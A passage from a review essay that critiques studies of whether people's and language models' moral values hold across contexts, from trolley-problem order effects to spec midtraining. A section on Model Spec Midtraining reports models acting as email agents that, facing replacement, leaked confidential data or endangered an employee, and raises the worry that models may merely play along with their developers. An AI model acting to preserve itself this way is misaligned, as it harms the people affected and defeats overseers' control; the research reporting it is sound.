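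The 2015 study did not reproduce this. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time after seeing the switch first and 62% of the time after the other order. The confidence interval for the difference excludes an effect as large as the original 16 points, although the two studies differed in several ways. There is strong evidence that order affects verdicts, but the evidence that it affects principles is mixed. Stated values are more like principles than verdicts, so it would be a mistake to assume that order affects them as much as it affects verdicts.

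A wrong verdict can also lead people to change a sound principle. Judith Jarvis Thomson questioned the doctrine of double effect with a case in which the side track loops back and the one person's body stops the boxcar. According to *Putting the Trolley in Order* (2011), intuitions about this case vary with the context in which people consider it. A conflict with such an unstable verdict may not be a good reason to change a principle.

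Varying order or wording reveals mistakes only if the varied detail is irrelevant. Even then, it can show that a group makes mistakes, but not which of the two answers is wrong. It also can't detect an error that everyone makes in every version, such as a prejudice that persists however the question is worded.

### Fixing the relevant features in advance

Researchers can instead ask people which differences should matter before showing them the scenarios. Someone might say that a child's age matters because young children can't foresee the consequences of their choices. The researchers would then ask how much say a ten-year-old and a sixteen-year-old should each have in refusing homework, which has larger consequences, and in choosing a hobby, which has smaller ones. Giving the ten-year-old less say about homework but equal say about hobbies would fit the person's stated reason, while giving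 boys more say than girls would not.

Asking people beforehand which features matter makes it harder for them to invent a reason for an answer already given. However, the method assumes people can list the relevant features before seeing a case, which a particularist such as Dancy would doubt. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants changed their minds, while deciding, about whether a feature mattered. Researchers should therefore let people add a feature later, then test it on new scenarios before accepting it as an explanation. If researchers write the list themselves, they are testing whether participants share the researchers' moral views.

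### Asking people which answer they would revise

The most direct method is to show people two of their answers that seem to conflict and ask whether they would change the first, change the second, or keep both and explain why. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Aaron Maltais suggested a similar approach, telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't know whether this would reduce the effect or strengthen people's wish to appear consistent, which he thinks helps to cause the effect. Even if the answers stabilised, they might still be wrong.

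Another commenter, Jeremy Pierce, objected as a particularist that finding a principle to fit one's judgments is the proper way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel answered that the principle may even be true, but if it depends heavily on the order of the cases, a consistent commitment to it doesn't drive the judgments.

This method assumes that a person's second thoughts are better than their first, and that the request doesn't push them towards a particular answer. Showing people two of their answers side by side suggests that something is wrong with the answers. Researchers could check for this by also showing people pairs of answers that don't conflict. If people revise those just as often, they are probably trying to please the researcher. Testing people again two weeks later, on a new scenario with the same difference, would show whether they stand by the reason they gave.

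### Learning contexts from human judgments

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to discover the relevant contexts from people's verdicts. Their 300 short scenarios (the appendix still describes a set of 60) covered six actions that break one of three rules: do not kill, do not deceive and do not break the law. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios, choosing to blame the action, support it or stay neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shot a stranger who was walking towards his barn late at night, and 59% of those who read it supported him while 18% blamed him.

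For each action, software grouped scenarios that had produced similar verdicts and called each group a moral context. It compared the verdicts on a new scenario, p, with the average verdicts in an existing context, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(r) × log(p(r) ÷ q(r))

where r runs over the three possible answers. D is zero if the proportions match. If D was below 0.12 for at least one context, the scenario joined the closest. Otherwise it started a new context, and the software later merged contexts that had become similar.

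A language model then described the features that scenarios in each context shared, in phrases such as "late at night". The software learned how strongly each feature indicated each context. To predict the verdict on a held-out scenario, it used the scenario's features to choose a context and gave the most common verdict in that context.

Morlat and colleagues say this matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, double the 30% that language models achieved when asked directly. The comparison seems too generous, because two of the three models often failed to give a permitted answer and the 30% apparently counts those failures as wrong verdicts. The third model, Qwen, always gave a permitted answer. The table shows Qwen's results, averaged over the prompts the researchers tried.

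| Action | Qwen asked directly | Learned contexts, using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

The learned contexts made predictions much better for three actions and worse for the other three. For both kinds of lying, the predictions were about as accurate as picking one of the three answers at random. The paper also does not compare the results with always predicting the most common verdict for each action. If people supported nearly all the killings that protected someone, that simple rule would also score close to 91%.

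Some of the contexts may have arisen by chance. Going by the farmer's percentages, about 17 people judged each scenario, but the researchers chose the threshold of 0.12 using simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgments each. With only 17 judgments, a scenario that belongs to a context will still exceed the threshold roughly 13% of the time because of sampling error. This estimate uses the approximation that 2 × 17 × D follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The merging step probably removes some of these false contexts.

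The contexts can't by themselves explain why verdicts changed, because the software defines a context by the verdicts. It would be circular to say that people supported an act because it belonged to a context they supported. Any explanation has to come from the features of the scenarios. For instance, explicit consent was a sign of a context in which people supported euthanasia, and it is a plausible reason for the change. But the scenarios differed in many ways at once, and nobody tested whether changing only the consent would change the verdict.

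Many features were also very narrow. Those for stealing included "bicycle for transport" and "toys from peers", which may each describe just one or two scenarios. The paper doesn't report whether the language model listed the features again without the held-out scenarios. If it didn't, the features used to predict the verdicts on those scenarios were partly drawn from the same scenarios.

The researchers also tried to predict verdicts from features they had fixed in advance and written into the scenarios by hand. These features predicted 94% of majority verdicts on illegal protest and 90% on euthanasia, but only 44% on killing to protect and 20% on self-interested lies.

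Even a perfect prediction would not show whether people were right to change their verdict. If participants had judged a theft more harshly when the thief was a foreigner, the software could have learned "foreign thief" as a feature, just as it learned consent.

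## Whether language models keep the same values across contexts

A language model is in some ways a better respondent than a person. Researchers can ask it about thousands of dilemmas in a day, starting a new conversation for each so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They can also give the same model every version of a question instead of comparing different groups of people.

Repeating a question reveals less about a model's values than about a person's, though. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same text. In a person this would suggest a firm view, but in a model it may reflect only the setting, and a small change to the text can still produce a different answer. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the two options in their dilemmas in *Growth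 First, Care Second?*, and about 7.5% of the models' choices changed. The number of options can also affect the answer, as GPT-4o's choices about sanctity showed. Estimating a noise ceiling for a model therefore requires rewording each question and reordering its options as well as repeating it.

A model's answers can also change with the task it is doing. This matters because deployed models often have to make choices that involve values while working for a user.

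### The same choice inside a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's choices change with the task it is given. The paper responded to earlier studies that had attributed stable preferences to models. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, had concluded that models have coherent value systems, which stayed consistent across translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text, but all of these changes left the model's task the same.

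Trhlik and colleagues had five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between two options at a time under five conditions. In one, the model saw only the question. In the other four, it chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line before the question named this task, which the researchers call the deployment context, and a line after the options told the model to reason within the task before choosing. The options stayed the same across conditions, so the task changed while the topic did not. The models made more than 1.2 million choices.

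In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two were matters of fact, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each trait, the researchers tested whether a model chose differently between each pair of tasks, and 37% of the 300 tests showed a significant difference. To see how much ordinary noise contributes, they also reworded the questions and varied the temperature for one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

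| What changed for Llama 3.3 70B | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Temperature had no visible effect, since about 5% of tests will be significant by chance even if nothing has changed. Three significant results in 30 could also be due to chance, which would produce at least three nearly one time in five. The effect of the task is much too large to be due to chance, although the comparison with noise covers only one model and the questions about countries.

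Trhlik and colleagues also say that the task matters far more than the order of the options. The 37% figure can't establish this, because the researchers showed every pair of countries in both orders and, for this analysis, kept only the choices that stayed the same. These were about 80% of the trials, so order affected a substantial share of the original answers.

The second experiment came closer to testing moral values. Its 50 outcomes included preventing one death in a particular region, saving 100 elephants, receiving or owing money, a nuclear war, and stopping the model's own shutdown. From the models' choices between pairs of outcomes, the researchers estimated Thurstonian utilities, which are scores based on the assumption that an outcome's appeal varies randomly around a fixed average.

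The rankings of the 50 outcomes under different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Both can be true because a rank correlation of 0.96 among 50 outcomes allows a typical shift of about four places. The models still generally preferred saved lives to money and money to debt, while outcomes ranked closer together changed places. Some categories of outcomes moved more than others.

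| Category of outcome | Average change in rank between two tasks | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The model itself | 2.7 places | 22% |
| Power and resources for AI | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 places | 7% |

A shift of a few places in a ranking can matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked, for six of the seven regions, preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in a video blog and for none under the other three conditions.

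The utilities also imply exchange rates. The researchers set "no change" to zero, so if a model gives one saved life a utility of 2 and $1 million a utility of 0.5, the life is worth four times as much. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the exchange rates from the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55. When the researchers expressed human lives in money, the highest rate was nearly twice the lowest.

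For a tenth of the outcome pairs, the exchange rate varied by a factor of 22 or more in the average model. This overstates how much the models' values changed, because ratios can change greatly when utilities are near zero. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.02 to 0.2, its exchange rate changes tenfold even though the model is still almost indifferent to it.

These results concern whether the weight a model gives a value carries over from one task to another. Five tasks are enough to show that the weights sometimes change, though they would be far too few to show that the weights never do. It is less clear why they change. A model writing a school essay may have different priorities in that task, or it may be writing what school essays usually argue, much as a speechwriter can draft one speech for a farmers' union and another for a conservation charity without changing her mind. The second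 explanation is most obviously possible for the video blog, where the model has to speak in the first person as the user.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects, but reply that the preferences depend on the task either way. That answer is enough for predicting what the model's article will contain, but not for deciding whether the model would also act differently. Researchers could test that by asking the model, after it finishes the essay, to divide a donation between two of the causes it compared. If the division were the same after every task, the shifts would be confined to what the model writes.

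### The same task with a different topic

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the topic. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, 600 each about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions to express each of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one question, a mother has just learned that her three-year-old will spend a day at the home of his father's new girlfriend. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind his father of family traditions.

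Huang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They calculated how often each model chose each value, and these frequencies correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models.

The researchers also describe the profiles as nearly identical across the five areas of life, but the correlation compares models with one another. It would be just as high if every model favoured achievement more at work than in a marriage, as long as they all shifted together. Another analysis, which plotted a separate profile for each model in each area, suggests that the models did shift. Relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and work, money and education formed another. The study is therefore strong evidence that models resemble one another, and some evidence that their weights change with the topic.

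Even the resemblance may be partly due to the options. Huang and colleagues also tested 47 Americans, whose average profile correlated at 0.99 with that of the models. Models and people may have the same priorities on average, but the options that express some values may also be better advice. Proposing a meeting seems the most sensible reply to the mother whatever the respondent values most, and an action written to express power will often sound unpleasant.

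Correlations varied far more across individual people than across models, ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of that variation is noise, because each value appeared about 43 times in one person's questionnaire and about 6,000 times in the full set of questions that most models answered. At a selection rate of 25%, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points for a person and about 0.6 for a model.

Chen and colleagues used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums, which cover career advice, friendship, questions for men and questions for women. GPT-4o labelled each of the two options in a dilemma with the value behind it, and the researchers grouped these labels into four broad values: growth, security, achievement and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose an option in every dilemma. A value's winning rate is how often a model preferred it to another value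 when the two conflicted, averaged over the three other values.

All three models favoured growth over connection in all four forums, although DeepSeek's preference wasn't significant in the forum for asking men (p = 0.10). But in every model, security won significantly more often in the women's forum than in the career forum, and growth won less often.

A different mix of dilemmas could cause this even if the priorities stayed the same, as in the Moral Machine example with jaywalkers. Averaging each value's results across the values it competes with helps a little, because a forum with many conflicts between security and growth then doesn't give those conflicts extra weight. But conflicts between the same two values can still differ from forum to forum. Security may mean keeping a dull job in one forum and leaving a frightening partner in another, and an adviser with constant priorities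 would recommend security more often in the second.

The finding that models prefer growth over connection has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues grouped the value "perseverance in love" under connection, but someone who asks strangers whether to persevere may have good reason to stop. The study doesn't compare the models' choices with people's in the same dilemmas, so it can't show whether the models give connection unusually little weight.

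### Averages, single outcomes and changed tasks

The two Reddit studies, which found stability, and Trhlik and colleagues, who found instability, measured different things. A value's profile or winning rate is an average over many dilemmas, which can hide changes in opposite directions. Trhlik and colleagues also followed single outcomes. In their data, the overall ranking was stable, but most outcomes changed places within it.

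The studies also differed in whether they changed the topic or the task. Having a model advise one person about a job and another about a marriage changes the topic, while having it compare the same two outcomes in an essay and in a video script changes the task. Stability across topics wouldn't predict stability across tasks, so the results don't conflict.

An experiment could vary both the topic and the task. Researchers could take dilemmas from each of the five areas that Huang and colleagues used and present each dilemma to a model as a plain question, in a news article and in the other three forms. They could then use the mixed logistic model described earlier to estimate how much of the variation comes from the topic, how much comes from the task, and whether some topics are more sensitive to the task than others. The results from Trhlik and colleagues suggest that choices about animals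 and human life would be more sensitive to the task.

The averages are enough for some purposes. A company can use a winning rate to see whether its chatbot generally encourages people to change jobs, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model will rank two patients the same way in a report and in a letter needs the result for those two patients.

### When the pressure rises

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) changed the scenario itself. They had GPT-4o write 3,302 dilemmas in which the conflict grows more severe over five steps. In their three-step example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet, then a stranger claims it but seems unfamiliar with it, and finally the stranger pulls a knife.

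Nine models chose between two actions at each step. From the second step on, they also saw the earlier steps and the choices they had made. Three language models had labelled each action with the value it represents, using the six concerns of moral foundations theory. The measure was how often a model chose a value when it was available, compared with 50%.

Care was the most stable value. All nine models chose it between 63% and 74% of the time at every step. The table shows some of the larger changes over the five steps.

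| Model | Value | Chosen at the start | Chosen at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fairness | 53% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | Liberty | 27% | 34% |
| GLM-4-Air | Loyalty | 27% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sanctity | 52% | 42% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models keep the direction of each preference and adjust only its strength. But in the last row, Claude went from slightly favouring sanctity to avoiding it, which contradicts this conclusion. They also report that most models' initial preference for sanctity shrank or reversed.

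The experiment tests whether a model gives a value the same weight from one step to the next, but between steps the stakes rose, new values entered the conflict, and the record of earlier choices grew longer. A model might keep choosing care because it still gives care the most weight, or because the conversation already shows it choosing care three times. A model would also be right to change some choices, such as by handing the wallet to a stranger with a doubtful claim to it once the stranger pulls a knife.

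Wu and colleagues also report that the models' preferences were non-transitive, meaning that a model can favour one value over a second and the second over a third, but the third over the first. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the dilemmas differ for each pair of values.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. The prompts described a person's situation and then asked the model to rate a survey statement about one of Schwartz's values. To apply pressure, the researchers varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, each at five levels, which gives 625 scenarios.

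Ratings of power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Social norms had significant effects on eight of the ten values, and hierarchy on six. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their overall sensitivity to the situation fell by about 12%, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. As with the writing tasks, a model may have rated the statements as the person in the description would, so the shifts may not be changes in the model's own priorities.

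A model can rate helping others as very important in every situation and still change its ranking of whom to help first. This may explain why benevolence was stable while outcomes about animals and human life were the least stable in the utilities estimated by Trhlik and colleagues. A choice between averting a death in one region and averting one in another depends entirely on that ranking, which a general statement about kindness doesn't specify. If this explanation is right, a stable answer to a survey about values would be poor evidence of stable decisions.

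### What models state and what they choose

Huang and colleagues compared the values in ten models' choices on the Reddit dilemmas with the values the same models reported in a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In the questionnaire, the models rated how well each of 40 short portraits described them. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the human participants.

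Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but their "actions" are options in a multiple-choice test. The comparison can show whether stated weights carry over to verdicts, but not whether they carry over to conduct. Each profile contains only ten numbers, one per value. If those ten were a random sample of values, the 95% interval around 0.32 would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the small difference between models and people is uninformative. And if some values produce better advice, a respondent's choices would differ from their questionnaire answers even if they applied the same priorities to both.

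In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked four of the models to pick the option that best expressed a named value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 6.6% when they told the models instead to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Most of the gap between the models' questionnaire answers and their choices therefore can't come from failing to recognise which action goes with which value.

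Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reason a model gives for a choice with the reason its other choices suggest. They tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After choosing, the model named the attribute that mattered most.

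For each model and topic, the researchers fitted weights to the choices in 400 problems and used them to predict the choices in 100 others. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and one drug is a level more effective than the other, efficacy contributes 1.2. If safety has a weight of 0.8 and the same drug is two levels safer, safety contributes 1.6 and counts as the main driver.

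The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices. A rule that gave every attribute the same weight was 11% less accurate, so the models' choices depended more on some attributes than others in a regular way. But the attribute stated in a model's output as the main influence on its choices matched the actual main influence only 61.0% of the time.

This 61.0% is closer to chance than it looks. Any sensible answer names an advantage of the chosen option, and often there are only one or two. If there is only one, it must be the driver. Assuming that the levels were evenly distributed, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would match the driver roughly 48% to 62% of the time, compared with 25% if it named any of the four attributes at random. The highest possible match rate is also only about 80%, because the researchers looked for the driver among the advantages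 of the option they predicted the model would choose, and that prediction was wrong in a fifth of cases.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the stated reasons are unreliable. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one inferred to drive its choice, and removed one or the other from the question. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. To learn what a model weighs, developers should therefore look at its choices before its explanations.

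The 80.4% shows that verdicts transfer to new cases of the same kind. Freedman and Toni fitted the weights separately for each topic, so the figure can't show whether verdicts transfer from drugs to policies. Safety is one of the four attributes in both topics, so researchers could test this by estimating how much a model gives up for safety in a drug and checking whether it gives up as much in a policy.

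Models' answers can also be inconsistent when they are asked for numbers instead of reasons. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give compatible answers to two types of question about the same preferences. They described a traveller or tenant to six recent models and asked how much that person would pay for certain flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to have no preference between it and another.

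Suppose a model gives $400 as the most a traveller would pay for one flight and $450 as the most for another. The flights cost $360 and $380. The first would leave the traveller $40 better off and the second $70, so the second could rise in price by up to $30 and still be at least as good a choice. If the model gives $80 when asked directly how much the second flight's price could rise, no single set of values can explain all three answers.

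Each model answered 48 such comparisons, 15 times each. The last column of the table shows the average error for hotels, as a share of the price, after the researchers fitted the best single set of values.

| Model | Question types disagreed significantly | Preferred offer reversed | Remaining error for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
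| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

For flights and apartments, the remaining error was much smaller, between 1.6% and 6.1%. The questions concern money and somebody else's tastes, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral values. The audit changed the question but not the scenario, so it tests something more basic than the four kinds of transfer, which is whether a weight stays the same when researchers measure it in two ways. If it doesn't, a difference between two scenarios could come from the questions instead of the values. People are inconsistent in this way too, but Ford and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't show whether models are worse.

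Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements of the six models, which makes it look the most consistent, but its remaining error for hotels was the largest. The test probably missed real disagreements, as it did with the economists' noisy surveys, because Qwen's answers varied more from one repetition to the next.

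## What a passed test shows about an alignment target

Suppose someone repeated the moral graph vote with random cards and proper controls, and found that people want a chatbot to help users reach their own decisions about homework as much as about abortion. A chatbot trained on this value could still treat the parent and the boy badly.

### The chain from a survey to a chatbot

Five links connect a survey to good behaviour, and any of them can break.

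| Link | How it could break in the homework conversation | Tests so far that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: people think the value counts in the new scenario | They think self-determination has no place in advice about a child | Approval votes |
| Priority: they agree on how much it counts there | They approve of it but put the boy's education first | Forced choices |
| Interpretation: the value, as written, settles what to do | One reader of the card leaves the decision to the parent, another gives the boy a say | Predictions from written value profiles, to a small extent |
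| Training: a model trained on the value acts on it | The chatbot praises self-determination and then suggests punishments | Tests of models' choices, but not of models trained on survey results |
| Endorsement: the people affected approve of the result | Parents find the replies useless, or their children resent them | None |

If each link holds in 90% of the new situations where the earlier ones held, all five hold in 59%. Perfect transfer of relevance would raise that only to 66%. (A chatbot can also do the right thing by luck when a link breaks, so these figures don't predict how often it would behave well.)

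Interpretation has had little attention, though it would be easy to test. Researchers could show a values card and five possible replies to 20 people who had no part in writing the card, and ask which reply follows it best. If their choices vary widely, the card doesn't determine what to do, however many people approved it. The models Huang and colleagues tested could usually tell which action expressed a named value, but a language model had written each action to express one particular value, which isn't true of the possible replies to a worried parent.

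### Limits that the moral graph's authors state

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge several of the gaps. They recruited only Americans, to save money, and don't know how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. People there might agree with the Americans more about which criteria are relevant than about which matter most. For example, the American participants supplied criteria about encouraging the woman to make her own choice and about finding her someone with more life experience. People in another country might recognise both but rank them the other way round.

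One weakness of the American ranking is that PageRank assumes judgments of wisdom carry over along a chain of cards. The researchers think this holds for at least one step and ask for more research on longer chains. They also expect some questions to have no wisest value, because one side can win only if the other loses. For those questions, they suggest separate personalised models or an ordinary vote.

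Another limit is that the cards describe how people choose, but a machine has to use them. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the ideal role of an AI system in therapy may differ from that of a human therapist. Even the card about curiosity has this problem, since it calls for noticing when the user's eyes light up. A chatbot that receives only text can't do that and has to guess what the equivalent would be in a typed message.

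Some situations have no human equivalent. The researchers mention Instagram's recommender, which decides what billions of people should pay attention to, and say a human in its position "would have some moral learning to do". They hope a very capable AI system could add new values and edges to the graph, and people could check them. As evidence that people can do this, they cite participants who endorsed values that others had judged wiser than their own. But those participants judged changes in how ordinary people make choices, with stories written to make each change look plausible. They might not recognise a bad value for running a recommender.

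The evidence on endorsement covers only the graph, not any model. In the survey after the process, 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. To judge this, they saw their own card and two neighbouring cards, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues write that full legitimacy would also depend on what the public thinks of the models' behaviour and its effects on society.

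The three researchers who wrote the moral graph study didn't know when they published it whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph. They were training one on a larger graph and expected an answer soon. The Meaning Alignment Institute has since released a model trained on synthetic conversations about values, but its release doesn't show that users prefer it. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues, including all three researchers, still listed as an open question whether values gathered this way can guide AI agents "in ways users would endorse".

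Their paper nevertheless presents moral graph elicitation as a way to uncover criteria that guide decisions across contexts, and suggests that moral graphs could guide AI representatives acting for the public. If a company's AI system planned infrastructure that affected millions of people, these representatives would negotiate limits on the project without waiting for a poll. Negotiation depends on the chain much more than advice does, because a negotiator has to concede one thing to get another. A chatbot that misjudges the parent's priorities can still leave the decision to the parent.

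Edelman and colleagues are more cautious about what already works. They call their broader approach "still mostly theoretical" and ask whether the method can scale to larger, more diverse populations. They add in a footnote that the method does not include using the winning values to generate or select replies, so the moral graph does not cover the training step.

### From a written value to a trained model

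Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to train a model on a graph but leave both for future work. In the first, the model writes several replies to a message, software retrieves the top-ranked value for that context, and people or another model rate how well each reply follows that value. In the second, the model writes one reply for each value that applies, and training favors the replies based on wiser values.

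Either way, the model learns from ambiguous examples. Good replies to the woman considering an abortion don't show whether the decision is hers because she asked or because she will live with the outcome, so a model trained on them could learn either rule.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a way to control which value a model picks up. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some companies write a specification, or "spec", that describes how their models should behave, and then train the models on example conversations that follow it. Li and colleagues added an earlier stage of training on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

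In their simplest experiment, the researchers used example conversations that all expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations.

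The two copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper, more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations had never covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random seeds. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well, so the conversations mattered too.

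The experiment shows that a written explanation can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. It also shows that if a values card gives the wrong reason for a set of good replies, the model can match every reply and still act on the wrong value in the next conversation. The cheese specs were easy cases, however, because each contained only one value. The experiment therefore tests whether a model applies a value in a new domain, not how much weight it gives that value against others.

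A second experiment tested behavior. A model works as a company's email agent, and the messages it reads indicate that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Its training examples were short conversations without tools or emails. The table shows how often two models took a harmful action, averaged over several such tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
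|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models given the combined training mostly made the large step from polite conversation to resisting temptation in an office. But the spec had prepared them for this kind of temptation. It covered how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The test therefore presented a familiar moral subject in a new format. A card gathered from interviews about abortion would not prepare a model in this way for a conversation about homework.

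The documents also matter less when examples are plentiful. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough examples that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions even without the documents. Adding the documents reduced the number of examples needed for the same performance to about a tenth.

A reader in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that a model should be trained on the documents before it has any concept of itself. Otherwise, it might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits, and play along. Li and colleagues replied that their method normally starts with a model at that early stage, but for the office tests they used models already trained as assistants, to see whether the method would help with models in use. The low rates of harm can't show whether those models had adopted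 the values or were playing along.

Related experiments have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes adapting the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Training on example conversations instilled the chosen traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt with a different kind of document. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. Both copies, and a third trained on neither set, then went through reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one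 trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. When the models had to act as agents, their average scores were about the same.

The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because OpenAI's documents didn't explain a spec and no example conversations followed them, but it suggests a control for their office experiment. On some of OpenAI's chat tests, both copies trained on text about AI behaviour did better than the third, perhaps because any text on the subject made it more salient. The cheese experiment rules out this explanation for its own result, because its two sets of documents led to different values. An office experiment could test for it by adding a third set of documents that discuss self-preservation at equal length without arguing against it.

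Later training can also undo a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used synthetic documents to teach a model compassion for animals, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* raises the possibility that a model learns most of the values in its spec, but with unprincipled exceptions wherever violating those values earns a lot of reward. Developers therefore need to test the finished model in situations where ignoring the value would help it complete its task.

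### Training a moral theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested a broader kind of generalisation. They took 680 ambiguous moral dilemmas and added the reasoning and choice recommended by utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences), deontology (by duties) and virtue ethics (by character). They then used reinforcement learning to train each model to follow one theory, and tested the models on unseen dilemmas. The alignment score rose by 0.757 for the utilitarian model and by 0.450 for the deontological one.

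These gains are hard to translate into numbers of correct answers. The score uses a softmax function, which turns the results for the three theories into shares that add up to 1 and can greatly enlarge a lead. Suppose a model's choices agree with the three theories 80%, 60% and 50% of the time. If the softmax first multiplies these rates by 10, the first theory gets a share of 0.84. A gain of 0.757 therefore doesn't mean 76 more choices in 100 were right.

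Part of the reward also went to reasoning that used words associated with the theory, such as "duty". An and Du capped this part so that it couldn't make up for a wrong choice. Because training rewarded these words separately, the trained model's use of them isn't evidence that duty decided its choices. The choices themselves are better evidence, and they show that training can carry a way of deciding into new dilemmas when researchers can work out the right answer in advance. Researchers can't do that with a values card, so the interpretation link needs its own test.

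### The same value in different words

People who approve a card approve one particular wording. If another wording of the same value would lead a model to act differently, their approval doesn't fully determine what the model does.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) measured this effect in programming. The researchers put short value statements into the instructions of an agent based on Claude Opus 5, and the agent then improved a program over 15 sessions. In one statement, about openness to change, they told the agent to prefer bold transformations to small, safe adjustments. They rewrote this statement as rules, as outcomes to weigh, and as traits of character, keeping its commitments the same. The table shows the average score over ten runs on a programming contest problem.

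| Version of the openness statement | Length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No values | – | 550,220 |
| Original | 133 words | 571,927 |
| Rules | 175 words | 559,659 |
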